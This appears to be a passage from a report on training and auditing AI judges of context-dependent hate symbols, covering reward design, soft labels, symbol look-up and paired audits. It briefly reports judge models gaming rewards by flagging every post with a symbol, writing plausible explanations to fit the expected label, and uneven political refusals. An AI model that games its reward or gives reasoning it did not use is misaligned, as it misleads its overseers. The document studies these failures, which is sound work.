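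The T-shirt with a rune and "Defend Europe" is the hardest of the three. The request contains less evidence of hatred than the post in the Oversight Board's case, which also showed a rifle and a swastika. The user might mean military support for Ukraine. But white supremacists use both the slogan and the Odal rune, and people in the street will see the two together whatever the user intended. If the rune is Odal, the assistant should decline that combination, briefly explain why, and offer to design a shirt with either the rune or a pro-European message. An innocent user loses little, since they probably didn't want strangers to take them for a neo-Nazi. If the user hasn't named the rune, the assistant can ask which one they want, since it needs to know that anyway to draw the shirt.

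An educational purpose could change this answer, but the form of the picture matters as much as the purpose the user claims. A police training slide with labels explaining the slogan and the rune would be of little use to someone printing shirts for a rally. A film's costume designer needs the artwork without labels, which a rally organiser could use just as well. The assistant would have to check whether the rest of the conversation supports the designer's claim, for example with a script in which the character wearing the shirt is plainly a neo-Nazi.

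## How can a model be trained to use context?

In several tests described so far, giving a model a caption, a country or a written exemption barely improved its judgment. Developers can try to change this through the training examples, labels and rewards, or by giving the model better information when it judges a post.

### Contrasting examples

If a model's training data contains hundreds of neo-Nazi swastikas and hardly any religious ones, the model can classify most examples correctly by treating the shape as proof of hate. Contrasting examples remove this shortcut. The developer collects pairs of posts that show the same symbol in a hateful and a harmless setting, such as an upright swastika on a neo-Nazi's jacket and on a doorstep decorated for Diwali. Training then pushes the hateful post's hate score above the harmless one's by at least a chosen margin.

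Let *h* be the hateful post's score, *b* the harmless post's score and *m* the margin. The loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce, is:

max(0, *m* − (*h* − *b*))

Suppose the margin is 0.5. A model that gives the jacket picture 0.8 and the Diwali doorstep picture 0.7 has a loss of 0.4. If training moves the scores to 0.9 and 0.2, the loss falls to zero. A model that uses only the shape gives both pictures the same score, so its loss stays at 0.5 whatever that score is. The margin controls only the gap between the scores, so the model also needs ordinary labels. With a margin of 0.3, scores of 0.9 and 0.6 would bring the loss to zero, but a platform that removes anything above 0.5 would still delete the doorstep picture.

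The nearest evidence comes from a related method called counterfactual augmentation. Someone edits a text just enough to change its correct label, and the model trains on both versions. *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (2022) found that this can make detectors of sexism and hate speech more robust, but also raised their false positive rates. One possible reason is that hate speech is closely linked to words for groups of people. If an editor makes an insult harmless by deleting the word "women", the model may learn from the pair that "women" is a sign of sexism.

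Pairs that keep the symbol fixed avoid that mistake but could cause another. If every harmless swastika in the training data appears with oil lamps, the model may learn that lamps mean a post is harmless, and then approve a photograph of a Hindu doorstep with an abusive caption. The data should therefore also include hateful posts with lamps and harmless ones with Nazi uniforms. Developers should test the trained model on ordinary posts, because models trained on such pairs tend to do well on more pairs of the same kind. *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* (2021) left pairs out of its test sets for this reason. Both papers studied text, so using a margin to separate religious swastikas from Nazi ones is still untested.

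### Labels that keep disagreement

A contrasting pair needs a clear right answer. Chance and colleagues found low agreement among the annotators they asked about reclaimed slurs, which suggests that many uses of those words don't have one. Developers usually settle such cases by majority vote. If two of five annotators see hate, the post is labeled "not hateful", just like a post nobody objected to. The label also depends on which annotators were asked. If 40% of a community would see hate in a post, a majority of five randomly chosen members would call it hateful about 32% of the time.

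A soft label keeps the split. Let *q* be the share of annotators who see hate and *p* the model's prediction. The loss is:

−[*q* log *p* + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)]

The slope of the loss is −*q*/*p* + (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), which is negative when *p* is below *q*, positive when *p* is above *q* and zero when they are equal. The loss is therefore lowest at *p* = *q*. For *q* = 0.4, using natural logarithms, a prediction of 0.4 has a loss of 0.67 and a confident prediction of 0.05 has a loss of 1.23. A majority vote would turn the same label into 0. The confident prediction would then have a loss of 0.05 and the accurate prediction a loss of 0.51, so training would teach the model to ignore the two people who objected.

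*An Adaptive Supervised Contrastive Learning Framework for Implicit Sexism Detection* (2025) describes a similar idea from Angel and colleagues, who trained a model to predict how many annotators would label a text as positive. MultiPRIDE, the competition on reclaimed LGBTQ terms, would suit soft labels because five people judged each post, but its organisers merged the answers by majority vote.

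A detector's measured performance can depend heavily on whether contested posts count as hateful. In *Explain the Flag* (Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues, 2026), three people labeled each test tweet. The paper's Claude-based detector was right in 98% of its flags when contested English tweets counted as hateful, but in only 47% when those tweets counted as harmless.

Soft labels are noisy when few people judge each post. If 40% of all annotators would see hate in a post, the share in a panel of five will typically be off by about 22 percentage points. Careless clicks also count as opinions. A prediction of 0.4 from a model trained on soft labels means that about 40% of annotators would see hate, not that the post has a 40% chance of breaking the rule. A platform therefore can't simply use that prediction in a formula that needs the probability of a violation.

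### Whose view decides

A single share can also hide a split between groups. In Desmond Patton's Chicago study, residents marked far more tweets as aggressive than social work students did, partly because they could read the hand signs. A developer could keep these readings separate by training a model with shared layers and a separate output for each group. The model could then predict that residents will see an insult in a "thrown down" sign and that students won't. This approach needs enough labels from every group, and it can still hide disagreement within a group.

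Someone must then decide which output to use. Suppose 90 cisgender gay men and 10 trans people judge a friendly use of the f-word, and 20% of the cisgender gay men and 70% of the trans people consider it hateful. Weighting every person equally gives a score of 25%, weighting the two groups equally gives 45%, and using only the group that objects most gives 70%. A platform that removes posts scoring above 50% would delete this one only under the last rule.

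More training can't settle that choice, because the model may already predict both groups' answers perfectly. Asking the affected community doesn't always settle it either. Hindu annotators are better placed to say whether a doorstep swastika is religious, while Jewish annotators know better whether it frightens them. If the platform's rule is about what the poster is expressing, Hindu annotators' answers should carry more weight. If the rule is about intimidation, the platform has to consider both groups' answers.

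### What author profiles added

Since the meaning of a slur can depend on the speaker, a developer might give the model the author's profile along with the post. MultiPRIDE tested this with systems built by nineteen teams to decide whether LGBTQ-related terms in posts from 2020 to 2022 were reclaimed. The organisers, Ferrando and colleagues, released 60% of the posts for training and tested the systems on the rest. Every language had a text-only version of the task, and Italian and Spanish also had a version with the authors' profile descriptions. The scores below are the average of F1 on reclaimed and non-reclaimed posts, where 1 is perfect.

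| | Italian | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1,811 | 1,461 | 1,711 |
| Reclaimed | 346 (19%) | 221 (15%) | 147 (9%) |
| Best score, text only | 0.898 | 0.778 | 0.642 |
| Best score, text and profile | 0.902 | 0.738 | No profiles |

Profiles added almost nothing. Of the 22 runs that teams entered in both versions, 14 did worse with profiles, and no run gained more than about 0.03. The organisers had expected an improvement because contextual information had produced large gains in an earlier Italian competition on detecting people's stances. One team blamed generic profiles, such as "Music lover" or "Madrid", for adding noise. Tedeschini and Fasulo had also found no benefit from turning the profiles into guesses about identity.

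These results don't show that the speaker's identity is irrelevant. The organisers had searched for posts containing words such as "pride", so the text often made the answer clear. The "not reclaimed" label covers neutral uses as well as insults, so the task doesn't directly test whether a system can distinguish friendly uses from hateful ones.

The high Italian scores may reflect little use of context. In the Italian test, 456 posts contained "trans", and only five were reclaimed. Three scrambled spellings of a slur for gay men appeared 61 times, always in reclaimed posts. A system could score well by memorising which words go with which label. Contrasting examples are meant to prevent this.

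Meta has also given models information about a post's author. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows a prompt with the account's name, profile text, stated country, follower count and recent content, but gives no figures for how much this information helps. Given the MultiPRIDE results and the loss of privacy, a platform should measure the benefit for each kind of case before using such information routinely.

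### Looking up the symbol

A system can also detect the symbol in a post, retrieve an entry that lists its hateful and harmless meanings, and give the model the entry along with the post. Ideally, the entry would date each meaning. An entry for the "OK" sign could record that the white supremacist meaning began as a hoax in 2017, that some extremists were using it sincerely by 2019, and that most uses are still harmless. A model judging a photograph from 2014 could then rule out the hateful meaning. Staff could update the entry without retraining the model.

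Liartis and colleagues built something close to this, though without dates. Their vocabularies have 3,904 English, 1,644 French and 288 Greek entries. The entries are based on Wiktionary and were mostly written by Claude Sonnet 3.7. Each entry covers a term's offensive and inoffensive meanings. One Greek word, for example, can mean "sister", "nun" or an insult for a gay man. When a listed term appears, a language model reads its entry and picks the meaning that fits. A second check looks for hate without using the vocabulary.

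With Claude, adding the vocabulary raised F1 on English tweets from 0.84 to 0.90. The system caught 89% of hateful tweets instead of 76%, and the share of its flags that were right hardly changed. In French and Greek, F1 rose by about 0.02. A small Llama model gained nothing overall in English, because it caught more hateful tweets but also raised more false alarms.

The design limits what we can learn from these results about over-enforcement. The system flags a tweet if either check finds hate, so the vocabulary can add flags but can't remove any. If the second check mistakes a nun for an insult, the tweet is flagged even if an entry explains the harmless meaning. A judge of context-dependent symbols should be able to use an entry to clear a post as well as flag it.

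One MultiPRIDE team, Avahi, gave Claude 4.5 Haiku information from a collection of reclaimed terms in Spanish and English. Its system came first in English, ninth in Spanish and near the bottom in Italian, which the collection didn't cover. The results fit the idea that this information helped, but Claude may simply be better at English.

The model can retrieve parts of a policy in the same way. In *Classification is a RAG problem*, Willats, Pennington and colleagues (2025) tested a system made by their employer, Contextual AI, that finds the relevant passages of a hate-speech policy before judging a text. After they removed furries (people who identify with animal characters) from the list of protected groups, the system correctly allowed 99% of the texts about them. But it then caught only 86% of attacks on Trump voters, down from 94%, although their protection had not changed. Editing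 the entry for one rune could likewise change verdicts on other symbols, so staff should retest those too.

Willats and colleagues also point out that gaps in the documents cause wrong verdicts however capable the model is. Look-up is therefore weakest on new codes, which have no entry yet. An old entry can also mislead, and a date would at least show the model that nobody had checked it recently. None of these systems was tested with dated entries.

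### Reasoning over a written policy

A traditional classifier learns a rule from thousands of labelled examples, so changing the rule means retraining the classifier. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open-weight models, released that October, that instead take a written policy along with the text to be judged. They reason about how the policy applies to the text and return a verdict with their reasoning. OpenAI first developed this approach for an internal tool, which it trained by rewarding judgments that matched those of human experts. With such a model, a Hindu community forum could write a policy that bans "the Nazi Hakenkreuz" but allows religious swastikas, and revise the wording the same day if it caused mistakes.

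These models read only text, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025), so someone would have to describe the doorstep in words. By contrast, *SafeVision* (2025) presents an open-source guard model that accepts images and follows updated policies. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a small model for text and images that can either reason about a custom policy before giving a verdict or give the verdict immediately. Users of *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) can rewrite the criteria for its built-in categories, which include one for extremist ideology.

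Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reported that OpenAI's larger model scored 46.3% on a company test, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5. An answer counted only if it was right under several policies, so accuracy on any single policy must have been higher. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better. Reasoning is also too slow and expensive to use on everything. OpenAI therefore often uses a small, fast classifier to choose what the reasoning model reads, so a coded symbol that the classifier misses never reaches the reasoning model.

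Newer general-purpose models also improve when they get more of the policy. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested several on posts from the social network Bluesky. On 1,000 random posts, adding detailed rules to short definitions roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to 25%. With the full policy, Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 0.60 and GPT-5.6 had 0.41, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation system. Giving Gemini past decisions instead of rules worked about as well (0.59) but took roughly three times as long and cost three times as much. Llama Guard scored 0.14, far below the 0.44 of the general model it was built from, and the full policy didn't close the gap.

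Only 27 of the 1,000 posts broke the rules, so a few verdicts could change these scores noticeably. The improvement also may not carry over to hate symbols. Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators use for intolerance and threats, so the detailed rules in the prompt came from the company that automates Bluesky's labels for sexual, graphic and self-harm content.

A model can also have an exception in its prompt and not use it. Majumdar and colleagues asked two open models to cite the rules behind their verdicts, and each left about half of the 177 rules uncited. When Gemma 4 called a post rude and Qwen 3.5 called it safe, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness, while Qwen cited the exceptions.

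### Rewards that teach a model to ignore context

Developers can use reinforcement learning to train a judge to reason. The model judges the same post several times, a reward function scores each answer, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. A poorly chosen reward can undo the benefits of all the methods above.

Suppose the model loses a point for each hateful post it misses and nothing for a wrongful flag. Of 100 posts with a rune, five are hateful. A model that reads every caption and misses one hateful post loses a point, while a model that flags all 100 loses none. Each miss makes the model more likely to flag similar posts, and the easiest similarity to learn is the rune. No penalty discourages it from flagging the other 95. The removal threshold given earlier, *R* / (*R* + *L*), leads to the same result. If a wrongful removal carries no penalty, *R* is zero, and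 any chance of hate justifies removal.

Deducting a point for each wrongful flag as well could cause the opposite problem. The model would lose 95 points for flagging everything and only five for clearing everything, so it might learn to ignore the rune. A balanced reward divides the penalty for a miss by the number of hateful posts, making it 1/5 of a point, and the penalty for a wrongful flag by the number of harmless posts, making it 1/95. The model then loses one point whether it flags everything or clears everything, and it can do better only by using something other than the rune. *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (2026) scores its systems on the same principle, using "balanced accuracy", which is the average of the share of hateful texts caught and the share of harmless texts cleared.

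The balancing has to be done separately for each symbol. If the training set also includes 4,900 harmless posts without the rune, a model that flags every post with the rune catches all the hateful posts and wrongly flags under 2% of the harmless ones. Its balanced accuracy is 99% overall, but only 50% among posts with the rune.

Balanced rewards also make a model quick to flag. With the weights above, flagging earns more reward on average than not flagging whenever the chance of hate exceeds 5%, the rune's base rate. A platform that wants to be 75% sure before it removes a post would have to apply that threshold afterwards, to a score that reflects the real base rate. Liu and colleagues found that reasoning models' scores cluster near 0 and 1, because the reasoning has usually reached a conclusion before the model gives its score. Averaging the scores from several attempts helped a little.

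Giving extra weight to some mistakes during training can change which errors a model makes. In their MultiPRIDE entry, *Challenger at MultiPRIDE*, Bayrami Asl Tekanlou, Bakhtiyarzadeh and Razmara (2026) penalised mistakes on the rarer reclaimed posts more heavily and then tuned the cut-off. Their system found 88% of the reclaimed Spanish posts, but 63% of the posts it labelled as reclaimed weren't.

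Even a balanced reward for correct labels doesn't ensure that the model reasons about context. When Liu and colleagues rewarded little besides the final label, the model's explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. They then added rewards for a suitable length and for reasoning that another model or people judged to follow the policy. On one task, this raised a small Qwen model's F1 from 0.49 to 0.61, although the margins of error overlap. For a rune, the reward for reasoning could depend on whether the model considers the caption and the setting. But they also saw models write plausible explanations to fit the expected label, and a model could learn to mention the caption without using it.

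Studies of hateful memes have tried similar additions. *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026) penalises reasoning that is too short. *ExPO-HM* (Mei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) first trained models on a policy manual and on specific types of attack, then rewarded confident correct answers and penalised confident mistakes. The full method improved F1 by up to 15% over ordinary reinforcement learning. Penalising false confidence seems useful for symbols whose meaning is unclear, but neither paper tested this on such symbols. The proposal to balance the reward separately for each symbol is also untested.

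Methods that reduce the amount of training data could remove examples of rare symbols that a model misjudges. Liu and colleagues had a model judge each training example six times and kept only the 61 on which its answers varied. Training on those gave an F1 of 0.88, about the same as training on all 677. But the method also discards examples that the model gets wrong every time. If the model called a Jain swastika a Nazi emblem in all six attempts, that picture would be dropped from the training set.

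## How can context-sensitivity be audited?

A judge trained to reason may cite a post's caption without using it to reach its verdict. An auditor can check this with a paired test, changing only the caption and seeing whether the verdict changes as it should. The test requires only the judge's answers, so outsiders can run it on a commercial service that keeps its model secret.

### HateCheck and its limits

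Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, an influential early test set of this kind. They interviewed 21 staff at 16 British, German and American organisations, most of which monitor and report online hate, and asked what moderation systems got wrong. They then wrote 3,728 short English texts in 29 groups. Eighteen groups contain hateful texts, and the other eleven contain harmless texts that differ as little as possible from hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants" as opposed to "I hate immigrants".

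The systems of the time did badly. Perspective API allowed only 16% of the texts that quoted hate to denounce it. It flagged 66% of the hateful texts containing slurs, but also 72% of the texts with reclaimed slurs. SiftNinja, another commercial filter, flagged 50% of the hateful texts and 82% of the reclaimed ones. The comparison is rough because the two sets of texts may contain different mixes of slurs, but none of the four systems tested flagged hateful slurs more often than reclaimed ones.

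HateCheck leaves out anything that depends on context beyond the text, such as a thread or a picture, and leaves out humour because people disagree about which jokes are hateful. Annotators agreed almost perfectly on the remaining texts (0.93, where 1 is perfect), so a wrong verdict is easy to identify. But the insiders who labelled reclaimed slurs for Chance and colleagues agreed little more than if they had labelled at random. An audit of context-dependent symbols needs both clear and disputed posts, and should score them separately.

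*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the tests to ten languages, with 36,582 cases according to *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023). *Multilingual HateCheck* dropped reclaimed slurs because most of the languages had no direct equivalents.

### Designing a new audit

An auditor first chooses symbols and communities. Symbols with many harmless uses are good candidates, because mistakes about them can affect many people. For each symbol, the auditor should list the communities that use it harmlessly and those it can target. For 88, the first list might include radio operators, racing fans and Chinese speakers, and the second would include Jewish users.

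Members of those communities then write the pairs. They can supply posts they would send and say what change would turn one into an insult. Other members should label the posts without seeing the intended answers. The auditor also has to write down the platform's rule, since the same post can be a violation on one platform and acceptable on another.

The third step is to add real posts, because invented ones tend to lack the misspellings and private jokes that real ones contain. A random sample of posts containing the symbol is best. If the auditor picks only posts that an existing classifier scored very high or very low, the sample will miss the uncertain cases in between.

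Next, the auditor has to hide the answers from developers. Röttger and colleagues published every HateCheck text with its label, so a newer model may have been trained on them, and its high score could partly reflect memorization. An auditor can publish a few examples and keep the rest private. A developer can still save and label the test posts sent to its service, so the auditor should replace some of them for each audit.

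Finally, the auditor repeats the test, because codes change and companies update their models. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial moderation services, three of which didn't disclose the date of their model. The main tests were run in spring 2024 and again that summer, with consistent results. Keeping some old pairs makes the rounds comparable, as long as community members confirm that the expected verdicts still hold.

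### One comment in six places

Suppose a comment consists only of "88". The platform bans praise of Nazism and attacks on protected groups, allows reporting and explanation, and leaves unclear posts up.

| Where the comment appears | Expected verdict | Likely cause of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Under a radio operator's goodnight message to friends | Allow | Treating the number as proof of hate |
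| Under a photo of a racing car numbered 88 | Allow | Ignoring the picture |
| Under the same photo, captioned "White power on wheels" | Remove | Treating racing cars as proof of innocence |
| Under a photo of a new synagogue whose address isn't 88 | Remove | Not knowing the code, or ignoring the picture |
| Under the question "What number do neo-Nazis use for 'Heil Hitler'?" | Allow | Confusing mention with use |
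| Under a radio club's welcome to its first Jewish member | Unclear, so leave up and refer to a reviewer | Being too sure of either meaning |

The last comment could be a radio operator's "hugs and kisses" or a neo-Nazi's greeting, and the commenter's other posts might settle it.

A judge that allowed everything would get three of the five clear cases right. The auditor should therefore also score pairs, giving credit for the two racing photos only if the judge allows the first comment and removes the second. A judge that always gives the same verdict would score zero on that measure.

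The auditor can then change details that shouldn't matter, such as the radio operator's name or the car's sponsor. The verdicts should stay the same.

### What to measure

An audit should report the judge's false positive rate and false negative rate (the share of hateful posts it misses) for each community, and say whether the posts are by that community or about it.

When the context is relevant, the main measure is the share of pairs in which both verdicts are right. Counting changed verdicts isn't enough, because a verdict can change in the wrong direction. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* describes a post warning people that becoming a "groyper", a type of far-right activist, would ruin their lives. A classifier correctly labeled the post harmless, but labeled it hateful after the researchers added a long explanation of who groypers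 are.

For irrelevant details, an audit measures how often changing the detail changes the verdict at all. Some services return a score, which makes small shifts visible. Hartmann and colleagues compared about 35,000 pairs of sentences that differed only in the group they named. Sentences with "gay" scored 0.24 higher for hate, on average, than versions naming the dominant group, while the broader label "LGBTQ+" added only 0.05. An audit that used only the broader label would have missed most of this difference.

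The auditor must decide in advance which details are irrelevant. In the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), models refused on average 14% of requests for politically critical material about permissive jurisdictions and 34% of those about restrictive ones. This gap is a serious failure if the country shouldn't affect whether a model helps someone criticise a leader. Someone who thinks a model should consider the legal danger to the user might excuse part of it. An AI judge assessing context-dependent symbols sometimes needs to consider the country, but it should rarely consider the author's name.

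Some models also give different answers to the same post, so the auditor should send each post several times and subtract this background variation. When Chance and Chang ran each query three times, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat gave essentially identical explanations every time. A model this consistent might still change its verdict if someone reworded an irrelevant part of the post.

For disputed posts, the auditor can measure the average gap between the judge's score and the share of annotators who see hate, much as Chance and colleagues did with Perspective. The baseline is the average gap for a judge that gives every post the same score.

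The reason for a flag also matters, because flagging a Diwali photograph for showing a family's address is a different mistake from classifying its swastika as hateful. In one part of *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of filters and guard models, 69% of Llama Guard's verdicts concerned intellectual property or privacy.

### When fewer false alarms mean a laxer judge

A judge can lower its false positive rate by flagging less of everything. On HateCheck, SiftNinja allowed all the neutral statements about protected groups, but it caught no more than 10% of the texts in any of the four sets that openly or implicitly derogated those groups.

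In an audit by Hartmann and colleagues, which used a set of 50,000 online comments, half of them hateful, Perspective wrongly flagged fewer of the harmless comments than Amazon's service did (3.3% versus 7.5%), but it missed more of the hateful ones (21% versus 8%).

AUC ("area under the curve") allows a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on the cut-off for removal. It is the chance that a randomly chosen hateful comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect. Perspective's AUC was 97.2% and Amazon's was 97.4%. The two services were almost equally good at telling hateful comments from harmless ones, but Perspective used a laxer cut-off.

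A judge can become more lenient without its AUC changing. Suppose three hateful posts score 0.90, 0.70 and 0.55, and three harmless ones score 0.60, 0.30 and 0.20. The hateful post scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of a hateful and a harmless post, so the AUC is 89%. With a cut-off of 0.5, the judge wrongly flags one harmless post and misses no hateful ones. If an update lowers every score by 0.15, the judge flags no harmless posts but misses one hateful one. The order of the scores is the same, so the AUC is still 89%.

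An exemption for reclaimed language raised ShieldGemma's F1 on the n-word by 0.29, although it lowered the scores of reclaimed and derogatory posts by similar amounts.

But AUC can't replace the error rates. Suppose a judge scores harmless n-word posts 0.6 and hateful ones 0.8, but scores harmless b-word posts 0.2 and hateful ones 0.4. The AUC is 100% for each slur. Yet with a single cut-off of 0.5, the judge flags every harmless n-word post and misses every hateful b-word post.

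To detect problems like this, Hartmann and colleagues mixed comments about one group with an equal number of random comments before calculating the AUC. Perspective's AUC was 98% for comments about Latino people but 87% for those about Black people and 86% for those about LGBTQ people, and using a single cut-off for all groups can't remove those gaps.

A judge that returns only "remove" or "allow" has no AUC, so the auditor has to compare both error rates. The judge has improved if false positives fall and misses don't rise. If false positives fall but misses rise, it may only have become more lenient.

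The labels also need checking. Two of the researchers reread a sample of Perspective's supposed false positives and considered 13% of them hateful.

### How many posts an audit needs

Suppose a judge wrongly flags 5% of one community's harmless posts and 10% of another's. The number of harmless posts needed from each community to detect the gap is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

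where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two false positive rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a gap that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With rates of 0.05 and 0.10, the answer is about 430. The judge would then wrongly flag about 22 posts from the first community and 43 from the second. To tell 5% from 7.5%, the auditor would need almost 1,500 posts from each.

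Most of the test sets described so far are smaller than this.

| Test set | Relevant posts |
|---|---|
| HateCheck, reclaimed slurs | 81 for all groups together |
| Chance and colleagues, n-word | 100, including derogatory uses |
| MultiPRIDE, reclaimed terms | 147 English, 221 Spanish, 346 Italian |
| Synthetic texts about Jewish people in the audit by Hartmann and colleagues | 200 harmless |
| Online comments in the same audit | About 1,200 harmless per group on average |

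Only the last is large enough, and it tests comments about groups, not context-dependent symbols. With 81 posts from each community, if one community's false positive rate were 5%, an audit could reliably detect a difference only if the other's were about 19% or more.

The posts must also differ from each other. Röttger and colleagues generated about 90% of their original texts from 460 templates by swapping in different groups and slurs. If a judge misreads one template, it may misread every version, so ten versions provide much less evidence than ten separately written texts. Using 430 photographs of the same doorstep would limit an audit's evidence in the same way.

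### How an average can hide a decline

Suppose a company's new model judges 90,000 harmless posts from a majority community and 10,000 from a minority. Compared with the old model, the false positive rate falls from 5% to 3% for the majority but rises from 10% to 18% for the minority. Wrongful removals fall from 4,500 to 2,700 for the majority and rise from 1,000 to 1,800 for the minority. The total drops by 18%, so the company can truthfully announce an improvement even though the minority loses 80% more harmless posts than before. Meta's claim that its new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans is compatible with a pattern like this.

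An audit therefore needs a result for each community and a limit on how much any community's result may worsen. But testing many communities also produces false alarms. If nothing has changed in 20 communities and each independent test has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a change, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%. Auditors should repeat the test with new posts before concluding that an apparent decline is real.

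### Checking the judge after launch

Hateful posts are much rarer on a live platform than in most test sets, which tends to make a larger share of flags wrong. With Amazon's error rates on the online comments, about 92% of flags would be correct if half the posts were hateful, but only 11% if 1% were. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found that among the 0.5% of tweets that models scored as most hateful, an average of 38% were offensive without attacking a protected group. The models also mistook tweets that quoted hate speech for hateful tweets.

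A platform should recheck a random sample of its removals, as Meta does, and a sample of the posts it leaves up. It needs both to estimate what share of harmless posts it removes and what share of hateful posts it misses. Suppose 10,000 posts in a month show a particular rune, and the platform removes 1,000 of them. If 30% of the sampled removals were wrong, the platform wrongly removed about 300 posts. If 2% of the sampled posts left up are hateful, it missed about 180 of the 9,000. By these estimates, it removed 300 of 9,120 harmless posts (3.3%) and missed 180 of 880 hateful ones (20%).

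The Oversight Board asked for a way to detect surges in wrongful removals, which requires a faster check than the monthly samples. If removals of posts with the rune jump from 30 a day to 500, the cause could be a faulty update, a neo-Nazi campaign or a new film about Vikings. Staff could immediately recheck 50 randomly chosen removals. If 30 were wrong, the true share of wrongful removals would probably be between 46% and 72%, which is enough reason to pause automatic removal for that rune. Staff would still need the monthly samples to catch steady errors.

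### Access for outside researchers

Outside auditors can send test posts to a commercial service, but they can't draw a random sample of what Facebook removed. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act may give them a way to get that data. Researchers can apply to a national regulator for access to a very large platform's internal data if they are studying risks in the EU, such as discrimination or threats to free expression. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to protect personal data. The detailed procedure took effect in October 2025.

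A research team could use this to request a sample of removed posts containing the Odal rune. The platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security. It can't hand over records it doesn't keep, which could be a serious obstacle because Meta lacks detailed data on individual symbols.

Researchers can also seek access to public posts under the same law. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made this too burdensome. The Board had already argued in *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* that researchers from around the world should get data on the effects of automated moderation. Article 40 only partly provides for this because the research must concern risks in the EU, so a team studying caste slurs in India might not qualify.

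### The Oversight Board's research on language models

On 1 October 2026 the Board announced a study of language models as moderators in the Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). It plans to publish guidance for the whole industry, drawing partly on early, confidential access to Meta's new system. It asked the public about six subjects:

- how language models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers
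- how to design these systems, including when to send a case to a person
- how to let models use context without adding bias or invented facts
- how well they handle languages with little training data, as well as images, video and audio
- how to explain decisions to users and handle appeals
- how to test and audit the systems

The access could let the Board examine errors that outsiders can't see. But because it is confidential, other researchers may be unable to check the Board's conclusions unless Meta releases the underlying results. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Board responded to the plans Meta announced in March by urging the company to publish test results showing how the models perform across cultures and conflict zones.

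A submission from CyberWell (2026), a group that campaigns against online antisemitism, recommended working with subject experts on training and testing; covering comments and usernames as well as posts; testing for dialects, slang, irony and codes; sending difficult cases to human reviewers; and regularly publishing error rates and appeal results. The Jerusalem Post's *CyberWell publishes guidelines to ensure AI safety standards, combat hate* gives some of the group's examples. Under a news post about the murder of Israeli embassy workers in Washington, commenters praised Hitler as "the half moustache guy". Filters that read comments without the post above them handle such cases poorly. Other users labelled Holocaust mockery as comedy, including a video that calculated how hard it would be to bake six million pizzas in five years.

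These would make good test cases, but an audit would also need harmless comments about moustaches, real baking videos and posts in which Jewish users joke about themselves. Otherwise a judge that flagged everything would get the best score. CyberWell develops datasets and evaluation tools for platforms, so it has relevant experience but also stands to benefit from the kind of testing it recommends.
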